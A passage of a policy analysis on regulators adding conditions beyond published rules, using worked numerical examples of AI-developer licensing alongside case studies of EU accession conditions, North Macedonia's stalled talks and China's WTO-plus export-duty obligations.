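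Suppose the licensor gains the power to revoke licences and add conditions at will. The chance of revocation after a detected breach rises from 0.8 to 1, and the expected loss from a breach rises from 280 to 350. But the same power makes developers less sure of getting a licence, so the probability they assign to getting one, a, falls from 0.6 to 0.45. Consider a developer that must spend 350 before the licensing decision. It would previously have applied, because its expected gain was 700 times 0.6, or 420. Now its expected gain is only 315, so it doesn't apply, and the stronger threat of revocation has no effect on its behaviour.

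Scholars of nuclear diplomacy have found the same difficulty, which Pauly calls the "assurance dilemma" in *The Art of Coercion*. He examines it in efforts to stop the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. He reports that strong states' attempts to coerce others succeed only about a third of the time, and argues that their targets often resist because they expect punishment even if they comply.

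Assurances don't always matter, though. In the formal model of *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, threats are widely useful, while assurances are needed only when the two sides would go to war without them. Similarly, in the licensing example, a developer that is 90 per cent sure of its licence will apply with or without the extra condition, so further reassurance changes nothing. Assurance makes a difference to developers near the threshold, which are more likely to be small or new companies with little experience of the licensor. It has also mattered a lot to countries that had to carry out difficult reforms before joining the European Union.

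### Demands that grow with performance

A developer may comply badly on purpose to avoid further demands. Economists first studied this problem, known as the ratchet effect, in Soviet-style planning. A factory manager who beat this year's target could expect a higher one next year, so he took care not to beat it by much. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a planner who doesn't know how productive a firm is, watches its output for one period and then revises the terms. A productive firm therefore has a reason to hold back and pass for an unproductive one.

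Suppose one developer can meet the extra condition at a cost of 50, while the others would each have to spend 150. If it finishes quickly, the licensor sees that it could do more and adds demands that cost it another 100 when the licence comes up for renewal. If it deliberately delays, which costs it 20, the licensor assumes its costs are the same as the others' and adds nothing. Delaying saves it 80 overall, and the licensor never learns how much safety work the developer could have done.

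The problem is hard to solve through better contract terms. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, showed that when a regulated firm's efficiency could lie anywhere in a range, no set of first-period terms can get every type of firm to reveal how efficient it is. Some type of firm always gains by pretending to be slightly less efficient, because it loses almost nothing in the first period and gets noticeably easier terms in the next.

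The ratchet disappears if the regulator can commit to its terms in advance. In Laffont and Tirole's model, such a regulator would offer the same terms in both periods and ignore what it learned in the first. They doubted that many regulators can do this, since one administration can't bind the next. A regulator that can't commit may have to reward candour. In Freixas and colleagues' model, the planner sometimes offers better initial terms than would otherwise be worthwhile, so that the firm shows what it can do. A licensor has no bonuses to offer, but it could give a faster review to a developer that volunteers bad news about its model.

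Officials now know how quickly Anthropic can train a new classifier, and some of the company's voluntary work has become a condition of staying on the market. Another developer might conclude that it is safer to do a little less than it could. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because a company that hides how fast it can work looks the same as a slow one.

Competition between licensors could limit the ratchet. Roland and Sekkat argue in *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market* that the government cannot keep its promises because it is the only employer of managers, and that a private sector of reasonable size makes those promises credible by giving managers somewhere else to go. A developer that could sell as profitably under another country's licence would have similar protection. But this option would also weaken the threat of revocation, because it raises W.

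### Demands that follow an investment

The example so far assumes that the developer has already trained its model. A developer deciding whether to train must also consider the cost of training, say 500. If it gets a licence and has to meet only the stated criteria, it makes 1,000 − 200 − 500 = 300, so it trains. With the extra condition as well, it still makes 150.

But once the developer has spent the 500, its only alternative to the licence is to earn 300 without one. It will accept any conditions that cost up to 700 in total, which leaves the licensor free to add 500 on top of the stated criteria. A developer that expects the licensor to add the full 500 expects to earn only 300 from a model that cost 500, so it never trains the model. Economists call this hold-up. The possibility of such a demand deters the developer even if the licensor intends to ask for only 150.

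Most of the evidence comes from utilities, whose pipes and cables have little use elsewhere. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many kinds of regulatory procedure worked satisfactorily as long as something kept officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, companies would not make long-term investments. Blackmon and Zeckhauser, in *Fragile Commitments And The Regulatory Process*, argue that even a regulator loyal only to consumers gains by committing itself to let investors recover their money.

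A detailed licence is one way to make the commitment. *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* (Spiller) describes a Jamaican telephone licence that tightly restricted what the regulator could do about prices and investment. Argentina, by contrast, left its government a great deal of discretion when it sold its telephone network, and only three outside investors wanted to take over the companies. But a licence like Jamaica's also stops a regulator from adapting to new technology, and Spiller suspected that its terms were generous enough to tempt a later government to reopen them. Being unable to adapt would be a more serious drawback for AI, where a licensor may discover a new danger within days of a release.

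AI developers only partly resemble utilities. *Transaction Cost Regulation* defines a utility by three features: many people consume its product, it has important economies of scale, and much of its investment is physical and sunk. The large AI companies clearly have the first two. Their data centres are less tied to one use than a telephone network, because a company can use the same chips for another model or rent them out. The cost of a finished training run is sunk, but the company can move the resulting model to another country, whereas a utility cannot move its water mains. Hold-up should therefore be a milder problem for AI than for utilities, unless a government can also control foreign sales, as the US government did in June 2026.

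### Effort goes to what the licensor measures

A developer can keep an extra condition and become less safe, because the staff who do the work may be taken off other safety work. The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom studied employees with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. If the employer pays for the measured tasks, a sensible employee spends less time on the rest. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991) thus explains why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and their staff would respond strongly to a bonus.

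Suppose a developer spends 200 on the stated criteria and chooses to spend another 150 on protecting its weights. The licensor then requires a classifier that blocks a particular jailbreak, which also costs 150. If the safety budget is fixed, the developer pays for the classifier with the money it had been spending to protect the weights. The licensor sees full compliance and a very good blocking rate. Total spending on safety is the same as before, but the weights are easier to steal.

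This depends on whether the budget really is fixed. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can usually find more money, but experienced security engineers are scarcer, and a deadline of a few weeks leaves no time to hire them. The danger is greatest where the neglected work is hard for outsiders to see, as with the protection of model weights.

A licensor that can't measure the most important work may do better to judge a developer's whole safety programme than to attach a sharp penalty to the one part it can measure. This is roughly equivalent to an employer's remedy of paying a fixed wage. But a vaguer standard makes it harder for the developer to know what will satisfy the licensor, which lowers a.

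### When an extra condition helps

An extra condition with its own fine works when the developer saves less by breaching it than it expects to pay, meaning that the saving (X) is smaller than the chance of detection (d) times the fine (F). X is small when the condition is inexpensive to meet, d is large when compliance is easy to check, and separate enforcement provides F. Strength in one of these can make up for weakness in another. For example, reporting a serious jailbreak to the government within a day or two costs very little, so even a modest fine should be enough, provided that the licensor sometimes hears of jailbreaks from others, as it did from Amazon.

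This says nothing about whether compliance makes anyone safer. For that, the condition has to reduce a danger or tell the licensor something about the risk that could change its decision. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous weakness, and a new test catches nine out of ten of the weak models while wrongly flagging one in ten of the sound ones. A model that fails the test then has a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a model that passes has a chance of about 1 per cent. The licensor can act on that difference. Had it demanded a share of the developer's revenue instead, as US officials did with Nvidia, the chance would have stayed at 10 per cent for every model. (Accepting a costly condition may also reveal something about the developer itself, which is the subject of signalling models.)

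Licensors have an ongoing incentive to ask for conditions that fail these tests. Stigler observed that an enforcement agency does not take full account of the costs it imposes on the people it regulates. An official who adds a requirement that costs a developer 150 and benefits nobody pays none of that cost. The official may also get credit for being tough, and is unlikely to be blamed if the requirement deters a company from applying.

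The hardest cases are conditions that would do a lot of good but are expensive and difficult to check. Suppose that protecting model weights against a foreign state costs 450. Meeting the stated criteria as well brings the total to 650, so the licence is still just worth having. If the licensor has only a 10 per cent chance of noticing that the protection is inadequate, the fine must exceed 4,500, more than four times what the developer earns with its licence. No developer could pay that or would expect the licensor to collect it. If inspectors could raise the chance of detection to 90 per cent, a fine of just over 500 would be enough.

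## Did countries meet the extra conditions for joining the European Union?

Since the 1990s, the European Union (EU) has asked many countries that want to join to do more than its common rules require. It told Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia to shut down nuclear reactors, and Croatia to help catch a fugitive general whom many Croats considered a hero. All four complied and joined. North Macedonia changed its name in the hope of joining, then faced further demands, and in late 2026 it was still refusing to meet the latest one. A government seeking membership weighs much the same things as the developer seeking a licence in the worked example: what it would gain by getting in, what it would give up to meet the conditions, and how likely it is that meeting them will be enough.

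### How a country joins

EU leaders set the basic requirements at a summit in Copenhagen in 1993. A candidate needs stable democratic institutions that protect human rights and minorities, a market economy that can withstand competition inside the EU, and the ability to take on the obligations of membership. The largest obligation is to adopt the *acquis*, the body of EU law. Negotiators divide it into about 35 chapters, on subjects such as fisheries, taxation and the courts, and now group most of these into six clusters. A candidate can ask for more time or a temporary exemption, but it can't negotiate the rules themselves.

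The European Commission, the EU's executive body, checks each candidate's progress and recommends the next step. The member governments must then agree unanimously at every stage (European Western Balkans, *Why constitutional change alone leaves bilateral conditionality intact*, 2026), and every member state must ratify the final treaty. Any of the 27 members can therefore hold up a candidate for a reason of its own, even one unrelated to the Copenhagen criteria.

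Those criteria are so broad that extra conditions are hard to identify. A demand that a country treat a particular minority better could be an interpretation of the published duty to protect minorities, but it is much harder to find a basis in the text for demanding that it close a particular power station. The EU later published additional requirements, known as "Copenhagen Plus", for the countries of the Western Balkans. These include cooperating with the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and settling disputes with neighbours. Once published, they were stated criteria for later applicants. But a neighbour that is already a member can largely decide when a dispute is settled, so a candidate still can't tell in advance what it will have to do.

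### The external incentives model

*Governance by conditionality* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2004) gives the best-known explanation of when candidates comply. Its external incentives model treats accession as a bargain in which the EU offers a reward and sets conditions for it. A government meets the conditions if it values the reward more than what it would lose at home by complying. If it fails to meet them, the EU usually just withholds the reward.

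Four factors affect whether a country meets the conditions. The first is how clear they are, because a government that doesn't know what the EU wants may put off reform or carry out the wrong one. The second is the size and speed of the reward. Membership attracts a government more than a trade agreement does, and membership in two years attracts it more than membership in fifteen, when somebody else will be in office. The third is credibility. The government must believe both the threat that the EU will keep the country out if it fails and the assurance that the EU will let it in if it succeeds. The fourth is the domestic cost of reform, which is often political, since a government may lose votes, a coalition partner or control of the courts. *The External Incentives Model Embedded* (Buscaneanu and Li, 2024) separates the costs of transforming a country from the costs of regulation.

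Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, who created the model, tested it against later research in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2017), a conference paper they revised for publication in 2020, and concluded that credibility mattered most. Turkey reformed quickly in the early 2000s, when membership seemed possible, and slowed down after 2005 as opposition to its entry grew inside the EU. Serbia agreed to a dialogue with Kosovo in 2011, when the EU made clear that it would otherwise block Serbia's path to membership, and the Commission promptly recommended Serbia for candidate status.

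The credibility of the EU's promise should be measured separately from compliance, because inferring that a country believed the promise from the fact that it complied risks circular reasoning. Böhmelt and Freyburg (2013) attempted this in *The temporal dimension of the credibility of EU conditionality*, using data on candidates' compliance with EU law from 1998 to 2009. Each of their 101 observations includes a probability of accession between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.51. They argued that credibility changes from one phase of the negotiations to the next, and they used generalised additive models, which can fit a curve where an ordinary regression would fit a straight line.

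A curve makes sense because the two kinds of credibility can move in opposite directions. As talks advance, a candidate grows more confident that the EU will admit it, but also that the EU has invested too much to turn it away. Compliance might therefore rise for several years and then slacken near the end. Böhmelt and Freyburg accounted for wealth, political and economic freedom, and time, among other things. These influences are hard to separate fully with so few observations, because the candidates closest to membership also tend to be richer and freer. Böhmelt and Freyburg also measured compliance with the *acquis*, which every candidate has to adopt, so their results are only indirect evidence about extra conditions.

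### Conditions compared with persuasion

Officials could in principle get the same reforms through persuasion alone. Kelley (2004), in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, tested this on laws about ethnic minorities in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania between 1991 and 1999. She divided the four countries' histories into 64 cases, each covering one issue under one government, and interviewed 76 people involved in them. In some cases no European organisation took part. In others, organisations only tried to persuade the government, by advising, praising or shaming it. In the rest, they also told the government that the country's admission depended on the law.

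| What European organisations did | Cases | Law met international standards | Partly met them | Did not meet them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Persuasion only | 25 | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Persuasion and a membership condition | 19 | 14 | 2 | 3 |

With a membership condition, 74 per cent of the laws fully met the standards, compared with 8 per cent under persuasion alone, which achieved little more than doing nothing. Where domestic opposition was strong, governments fully met the standards in seven of 12 cases with a condition and in none of 15 with persuasion alone.

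In Latvia, a membership condition worked within two months. About 700,000 residents had no Latvian citizenship after the country left the Soviet Union. In June 1994, parliament passed a law with annual quotas for naturalisation so tight that tens of thousands of people would have died before they could become citizens. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, said it could not admit a country with such a law. The prime minister asked the president to send the law back to parliament, which removed the quotas by the end of July.

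In Estonia, an envoy of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had been pressing the government since the early 1990s to give citizenship to stateless children. Estonia already belonged to that organisation, so the envoy could not offer membership in return. The EU made the same demand in July 1997. The Estonian government took up an amendment that December, days before EU leaders met to choose which countries to invite to membership negotiations. Parliament rejected the change twice before passing it a year later.

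The Council of Europe admitted Romania too early, in 1993, after Romania promised to pass a law on minorities. Once Romania was a member, the council's visitors could only complain. Romania never passed the law, although parts of it later appeared in other laws.

Kelley's comparison has some weaknesses. The organisations did not attach conditions at random, and they may have pushed harder in other ways on the issues they cared about most. But they got involved more often where domestic opposition was high, which should have made conditions look less effective than they are. They also never used a condition without persuasion, so conditions may work only when someone is also explaining what to do. Kelley found that persuasion often influenced the content of a reform even though the condition was the motive for it.

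She also suggests that conditions succeeded partly because the organisations usually named a problem and let each country work out its own solution. Latvia's parliament had to abolish the quotas, but its politicians helped choose what replaced them. A licensor could likewise ask a developer to stop a particular kind of misuse without saying which classifier to build.

Conditions failed most clearly when they threatened a leader's power. Slovakia's prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, backed down on a harsh penal code but insisted on changing the election laws and refused to allow bilingual school certificates. He relied on nationalist voters and coalition partners, and he valued staying in office more than EU membership.

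### Closing reactors and finding a general

The nuclear closures were clearer examples of extra conditions, because the reactors had not failed any design standard in EU law. Lithuania's Ignalina plant had two reactors of the same general type as Chernobyl's. Bulgaria's Kozloduy and Slovakia's Bohunice had older Soviet reactors of a different type, without the strong containment buildings that Western regulators expected. Western governments had wanted all of them shut since the early 1990s.

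In autumn 1999, Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia gave in to the EU's demand that they close certain nuclear reactors, just before a December summit that invited them to open accession talks. All three met their deadlines. Bulgaria closed two reactors at the end of 2002 and two more on 31 December 2006, the day before it joined. Lithuania and Slovakia joined in 2004, before their deadlines. Slovakia closed its two reactors in 2006 and 2008, and Lithuania closed one in 2004 and the other in 2009.

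Closing the reactors was a major sacrifice. Ignalina supplied most of Lithuania's electricity, and Bulgaria argued that it had already modernised the two newer reactors at Kozloduy enough to run them safely. But the conditions were very clear, since anyone can check whether a reactor is producing power. The EU also paid towards decommissioning, and the closure dates became part of the accession treaties, so keeping a reactor running past its date would have broken EU law after entry. Slovakia came close to doing this in January 2009, when a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off its gas and the government announced that it would restart a reactor at Bohunice. The Commission objected that this would breach the treaty, the gas supply resumed, and the reactor stayed off.

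Croatia's condition was less precise. The EU demanded full cooperation with the tribunal that was trying crimes from the Yugoslav wars, which in practice meant helping to find General Ante Gotovina. In March 2005 the EU postponed the start of Croatia's accession talks because Gotovina was still at large. The talks began in October, after the tribunal's chief prosecutor reported that Croatia was cooperating fully. Spanish police arrested Gotovina in the Canary Islands in December.

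The prosecutor's role probably helped Croatia, because if the member governments alone had judged its cooperation, any of them could have kept asking for more. An outside assessor with a narrow question made that harder. The condition was still uncomfortable for a government that might have done everything possible and failed to find one man. Gotovina's case also shows why compliance with a condition should be judged separately from the condition's purpose. The tribunal convicted him in 2011 but acquitted him on appeal the following year. Croatia had still submitted the case to the court, as the EU wanted.

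Croatia later met other difficult demands. In December 2010, near the end of the talks, it arrested Ivo Sanader, a former prime minister from the governing party. Trauner (2009) found that Croatia's reforms in justice and home affairs followed a similar logic to those of earlier candidates, although the EU had set stricter conditions. Croatia joined in 2013. By then, the country now called North Macedonia had been a candidate for more than seven years without starting talks.

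### North Macedonia

The Republic of Macedonia applied to join the EU in 2004 and became a candidate in December 2005. The Commission repeatedly recommended that talks begin, but from 2009 Greece blocked them because it objected to the country's name, which it shares with a Greek region. The Copenhagen criteria include no condition about a country's name. The wait seems to have done harm, since according to Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, the country adopted EU rules more slowly after 2010, while the government tightened its hold on state institutions.

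In 2018 a new government agreed with Greece to call the country North Macedonia. Parliament changed the constitution by a two-thirds majority, and Greece lifted its objection. The country made this large concession even though the EU had promised no date of entry. NATO let the country in, but in October 2019 France blocked EU accession talks, chiefly because President Emmanuel Macron wanted the EU to reform its admission procedure first, which was outside North Macedonia's control.

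EU leaders endorsed the start of membership talks with North Macedonia in March 2020, after the EU revised its accession procedure. Bulgaria then blocked the talks in a dispute over history, language and identity. In July 2022, France brokered a compromise in which Bulgaria lifted its veto and North Macedonia agreed to add Bulgarians to the peoples named in its constitution. The talks formally opened that month, and officials finished comparing the country's laws with the EU's in December 2023. Negotiators have not since opened any of the six clusters of negotiating chapters, because North Macedonia's parliament hasn't passed the constitutional amendment.

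When Bulgaria first insisted on the amendment, it was, by the definitions used here, a late condition applied to a single applicant. It has been in the published terms since 2022, and EU officials treat it as settled. Fakti.bg's *Why North Macedonia Is Treading Water on Its Path to the EU* reports that Gert Jan Koopman, the Commission official in charge of enlargement, said no member state was blocking North Macedonia and the country was "unwilling to do what it knows is necessary".

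North Macedonia's Prime Minister Hristijan Mickoski, in office since 2024, wants a guarantee that no more demands will follow. António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, has tried to provide one. He said in Skopje in May 2025 there was "no longer any room to ask for anything more" (ABC News, *North Macedonia's path toward full EU membership stalled by impasse with Bulgaria*). A year later he repeated that the country need only carry out its 2022 commitments and "nothing more", according to the Greek site Reporter.gr (2026). Mickoski still refused to back the amendment without guarantees, the Serbian newspaper Politika (2026) reported in June.

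The terms of the talks support his doubts. The negotiating framework makes good relations with Bulgaria part of the assessment of progress, and requires the Commission to report on them at every conference between the EU and North Macedonia. A joint commission of historians is supposed to settle disputes about the past, but its work has stalled for years. A Skopje academic argued in European Western Balkans that Bulgaria could cite this lack of progress at any later stage, however well North Macedonia had done with its other reforms. Costa has no control over Bulgaria's vote, and his own remarks can't have reassured people in Skopje who remembered the words "nothing more". At a summit in November 2026 he said that he looked forward to "further progress in resolving bilateral issues", according to SkopjeDiem's *EU-Western Balkans Summit Focuses on Growth Plan, Single Market, Reforms* (2026).

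The refusal has other causes besides mistrust. A survey reported in UA.News' *North Macedonia has not opened a single EU negotiation cluster* found that 71 per cent of people supported joining the EU but only 24 per cent supported the amendment. Among ethnic Macedonians, support for the amendment was 11 per cent. Mickoski's party had also opposed the name change. Even a fully credible promise from Bulgaria might therefore not produce a two-thirds majority.

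The name change had also been deeply unpopular, yet parliament passed it. People have since seen that the concession did not bring what they expected. President Gordana Siljanovska-Davkova said in November 2026 that her country had amended its constitution 26 times, mostly because others had imposed the changes, according to Tv Klan's *Dy dekada pritje për BE-në, një tjetër pengesë nga Bullgaria* (2026). On balance, North Macedonia's case looks like a failure of assurance, made worse by the political difficulty of complying at home. The earlier disappointment added to that difficulty, because any politician who now supports the amendment has to explain why this time will be different.

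Two proposals could reduce this risk. Mickoski has said he would amend the constitution if Bulgaria first approved his country's membership, but Bulgaria would then have to give up its leverage before getting anything. His party had earlier suggested that parliament pass the amendment at once and bring it into force only when the country joined, but Bulgaria rejected this. The earlier plan would not have prevented new demands, but it would have ensured that North Macedonia's constitution did not change unless the country became a member.

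Meanwhile, North Macedonia continues to reform where smaller rewards are available. The Commission positively assessed its work under the Growth Plan, an EU fund that pays Western Balkan governments as they complete reforms, according to Fakti.bg's *EC*. The November summit brought the country another €75 million. Marta Kos, the EU's enlargement commissioner, counted it among the candidates whose laws were best prepared. Albania, which started talks on the same day in 2022, could finish them by the end of 2027.

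### What lasted after entry

Between 2008 and 2015, most of the countries that joined the EU from 2004 onwards received fewer formal warnings for breaking EU law than most of the older members. Poland was the main exception. Sedelmeier had already reported a surprisingly good record among the new members in a 2008 study. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier were therefore wrong about ordinary EU law when they predicted that compliance would fall after countries joined. They had expected this because a country can't lose its EU membership for bad behaviour.

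Later studies of how officials applied EU directives did not find generally worse practice in the new members than in the old. Some researchers had suspected that the new members copied EU rules into their statute books and then ignored them, a breach that may not lead to a warning if nobody complains. The EU can still penalise countries after they join, since the Commission can take them to court and the judges can impose fines. Preparation before entry may also have helped, as new members that had built stronger offices for carrying out EU law tended to comply better afterwards.

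The record on democracy is much worse. Governments in Hungary from 2010 and Poland from 2015 concentrated power and weakened checks on it. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights for serious and persistent breaches of its values, but all the other governments must first agree that such a breach has happened. Two governments that both risk suspension can therefore protect each other. The EU had more success where it could use ordinary law. When Hungary forced judges to retire early, the Commission won in court, but the government mostly compensated the judges instead of giving them their old jobs back.

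Unusually, Bulgaria and Romania still had to meet some conditions after they joined the EU in January 2007. The Commission doubted that they had done enough about corruption and the courts, so it set benchmarks and published regular reports on their progress. The EU could refuse to recognise some of their court decisions during the first three years, but it never did. The arrangement was meant to be temporary but lasted until September 2023.

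Other members used the reports in decisions about Schengen, the area without routine border checks, although the published rules did not mention this use. Bulgaria and Romania had met the technical criteria for Schengen by 2011, but the Netherlands blocked them, citing the Commission's concerns about corruption. Austria later objected because of migration, and the two countries joined fully only in January 2025. Their record on corruption improved unevenly during those years, and it's difficult to say how much the delay contributed. The delay did show other candidates that extra conditions might continue after they joined the EU.

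### Whether they would have done it anyway

Most of these countries badly wanted to join the EU and were becoming democracies in any case, so some of their reforms would have happened without any conditions. Haughton, who used Slovakia as his example, accepted that the EU had ensured specific changes but argued that its power to transform countries was limited. Slovak voters removed Mečiar from office in 1998, and the next government wanted many of the reforms for its own reasons.

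In *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, Schimmelfennig (2005) argued that the prospect of joining the EU and NATO was necessary for lasting compliance in countries that had violated liberal norms. On this account, other countries, such as the Czech Republic, could have reached much the same point on their own.

The objection is weaker against extra conditions than against conditions in general. Lithuania did not want to close the plant that produced most of its power. Estonia wanted to join the EU throughout the 1990s but ignored years of advice about stateless children until the EU linked the advice to membership. The EU's conditions gave both countries more to lose by refusing.

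It is harder to tell whether reforms on paper changed people's lives. Kelley measured laws, and a naturalisation law helps only those who then become citizens. Progress in Latvia and Estonia was slow, which she attributed mainly to the number of people involved. Reactor closures are easier to judge, because a government can neglect a law on minorities after passing it but can't restart a reactor it has dismantled.

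### How a company differs from a candidate state

An AI developer can decide much faster than a state. Mickoski needs the votes of two-thirds of parliament, while Anthropic switched off its models within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter. A developer must consider its shareholders, staff and customers, but they usually have no formal veto over a new safeguard. Internal opposition should therefore prevent compliance less often in a company than in a government.

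Delay also hurts an AI developer more than a candidate country such as North Macedonia, because an AI model may be out of date within a year. A licensor can use this to get a developer to agree quickly to an extra condition, even a bad one. The developer also has less time to find out whether the licensor keeps its promises.

A licensor also keeps more power after entry than the EU does. A new EU member gets a vote and can't be expelled, so the EU loses most of its leverage over the member on matters outside its courts' jurisdiction. A licensor can revoke a licence for as long as the developer needs one, so its conditions should last better, but it can also keep adding to them. Greece and Bulgaria, as EU members, got a vote on what the EU asked of later applicants, while a developer gets no vote on what the licensor asks of others.

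A single national licensor would at least avoid the EU's problem of 27 vetoes. If the head of the agency promised to make no more demands, no other country could overrule the promise, although another department of the same government might. An international licence that needed every participating government's consent would bring the problem back. A developer could meet the shared standard and still wait years because one government was withholding its consent to get a data centre.

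## Did extra promises hold at the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund?

The EU has much less leverage over a country once it has joined, but a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) that breaks an extra promise it made on joining can face a case before a tribunal for as long as it belongs. China lost two such cases over a promise to stop taxing exports, and then abolished the duties. A government that breaks an extra promise to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) may not receive the next part of its loan, yet IMF borrowers have carried out only about half of the structural reforms they promised.

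### Joining "on terms to be agreed"

The WTO oversees the rules of trade among its members. It replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1995, although the GATT's text remains part of its rules. Under Article XII of the WTO's founding agreement, a state that controls its own trade policy may join "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO". The article doesn't list the terms or limit them.

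A country applying to join the WTO negotiates over its laws with a working party open to any interested member, and over tariffs with individual members separately. Tang and Wei (2008), in *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*, report that the median applicant that joined between 1995 and 2001 waited 71 months. China waited 15 years, and the date of its entry in December 2001 depended largely on Mexico, the last member to sign a bilateral deal. Existing members have a further threat during the talks because they can negotiate with an applicant and then refuse to apply WTO rules to it, as the United States did with Mongolia, Georgia and the Kyrgyz Republic.

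Tariff promises have always differed from country to country, but the WTO's rules of conduct are supposed to be the same for every member. *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the WTO Legal System* (Qin, 2003) describes Article XII as a loophole in this principle. A "WTO-plus" obligation is a promise by a new member that goes beyond what the WTO agreements require of all members. Few existed before China joined. The most extensive were promises by nearly all new members to join, or negotiate to join, an optional agreement on government purchasing, and by former communist countries to keep reporting on privatisation.

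China promised far more. The main text of its accession protocol, the treaty that sets out its terms, runs to 11 pages, while other new members had two pages of standard text. The protocol also makes 143 paragraphs of the working party's report binding. Among other things, China agreed to:

- let companies and individuals appeal to a court against any official decision on trade;
- answer anyone's questions about its trade rules within 30 days, or 45 in exceptional cases;
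- give the public a chance to comment on most new trade laws before they take effect;
- translate every trade law and regulation into English, French or Spanish within 90 days of its taking effect.

These were extra conditions in the sense used here, because they came up in negotiations after China had applied and they bound China alone. But they were written down, so China and its trading partners could at least check what China had agreed to do.

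More than 20 national bodies in China, as well as the provinces, could issue laws or rules, and Qin thought China was almost certain to miss the deadline for translating them. By December 2002 the US Trade Representative was reporting that China had fallen behind, largely because it had issued so many laws that year. No government seems to have brought a case over translation alone, probably because a late translation harms an exporter much less than a tariff does.

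A book chapter, *The WTO-Plus Obligations*, denies that such promises create two classes of member. It argues that every accession is negotiated individually, and that the terms must change from earlier accessions if the system is to develop. This is a fair defence of asking new members for something new. But old members don't have to do the same (the United States, for example, has never had to translate its trade laws into Chinese), and the chapter's argument doesn't explain why.

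### China's promise on export duties

WTO rules forbid most export quotas but allow members to tax exports. China gave up most of this freedom when it joined, promising to abolish export duties on all but 84 listed products and to keep the duties on those below fixed ceilings. But by 2009 it was using duties, quotas or both to restrict exports of nine raw materials, including bauxite, coke and zinc. The United States, the EU and Mexico complained about the restrictions, which tend to make a material more expensive abroad than at home and so help Chinese manufacturers who use it.

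China replied that it was protecting the environment and conserving scarce resources. Article XX of the GATT allows members to break its rules for these purposes, under certain conditions. The question was whether the exceptions also covered a promise in China's protocol but not in the GATT.

In January 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body, which then heard appeals in trade disputes, decided that the exceptions in Article XX did not apply to China's promise on export duties. The protocol's paragraph on export duties contains two exceptions, one for the 84 listed products and one for customs fees, and it doesn't mention Article XX. Another paragraph, on the right to import and export, preserves China's right to regulate trade "in a manner consistent with the WTO Agreement". The Appellate Body had treated those words as a link to Article XX in an earlier case, but it found no such link in the paragraph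 on duties.

China also pointed to a note, attached to the list of 84 products, that allows it to raise duties in "exceptional circumstances". The judges read the note as allowing increases only for products on the list, and only up to the ceiling. Eight of the nine materials were not on the list.

Lawyers severely criticised the decision. Qin (2012), in *The Predicament of China's "WTO-Plus" Obligation to Eliminate Export Duties*, pointed out that the exceptions apply to even the most basic GATT rules, such as the duty not to discriminate between trading partners. The decision had therefore made China's promise on export duties the most "sacred" obligation in the system, although nobody had given a reason for treating it that way. She thought China's negotiators, who had little experience of the WTO, had simply accepted loose drafting. Bronckers and Maskus (2014), in *China–Raw Materials*,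 called it "deplorable" to assume that a state can sign away its right to pursue public policies that other members accept.

The panel that first heard the dispute also found that China would have lost even if the Article XX exception had applied. China had restricted what foreigners could buy without similarly restricting its own industries, so it could not show that the duties were meant to protect the environment. China didn't appeal this finding.

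Later applicants could learn from China's mistake. Ukraine's terms, agreed in 2008, also restrict export duties, but they refer explicitly to Article XX. A developer negotiating with a licensor could similarly ask that a condition on its model include the same emergency exceptions as the published rules.

### What China did after losing

The second dispute began on 13 March 2012, three weeks after the WTO adopted the first ruling. The United States, the EU and Japan challenged China's export duties and quotas on tungsten, molybdenum and rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In its *First Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2013), the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) accused China of keeping or even strengthening restrictions it had promised to lift. China lost before the panel in March 2014 and on appeal that August. The parties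 then agreed on a deadline of 2 May 2015 for China to comply, according to USTR's *Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum*.

China met the deadline. In January 2015 it replaced the quotas with export permits, according to *China eases export restrictions of rare earth metals* (2015), a note from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland. At the beginning of May it abolished the duties and introduced a resource tax of 7 to 27 per cent of the metals' sale price to make up for the lost revenue, according to BOFIT's *China ends export duties on rare-earth metals* (2015).

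The tax probably wasn't a way around the ruling, because the complaint was that foreigners paid more than Chinese buyers, and a tax on the sale price raises the metal's price for both. It should also do more for conservation than an export duty, because it gives Chinese factories a reason to use less metal.

The permits are more doubtful. The United States worried at the time that they could become de facto quotas, according to IndustryWeek's *China Scraps Rare Earths Export Quota After WTO Ruling* (2015). China has since required export licences for various medium and heavy rare earths by listing them as goods with both civilian and military uses. It later suspended some of its other controls, according to *China Suspends Export Controls*, a guide by the law firm Pillsbury. An export licence isn't an export duty, so these controls don't break the promise China made in 2001. But they can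 restrict supply at least as tightly, and the WTO's rules contain a separate exception for security. The tribunal got China to stop using the duties covered by its promise, but China could still restrict exports in other ways.

The remedy was also slow, with more than three years between the complaint about rare earths and China's deadline to comply. WTO rulings generally apply only to the future, so China didn't have to compensate foreign buyers for the duties they had already paid. World prices had soared after China cut its export quotas in 2010, but by 2015 exports had been below the quotas for several years, so ending the quotas was unlikely to affect prices much.

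China sometimes changed its policies before a ruling. In 2004 the United States complained that tax rebates for Chinese chip makers broke the terms of the protocol, and China agreed to stop paying them, apparently because it might have lost the case.

### Did countries that promised more gain more?

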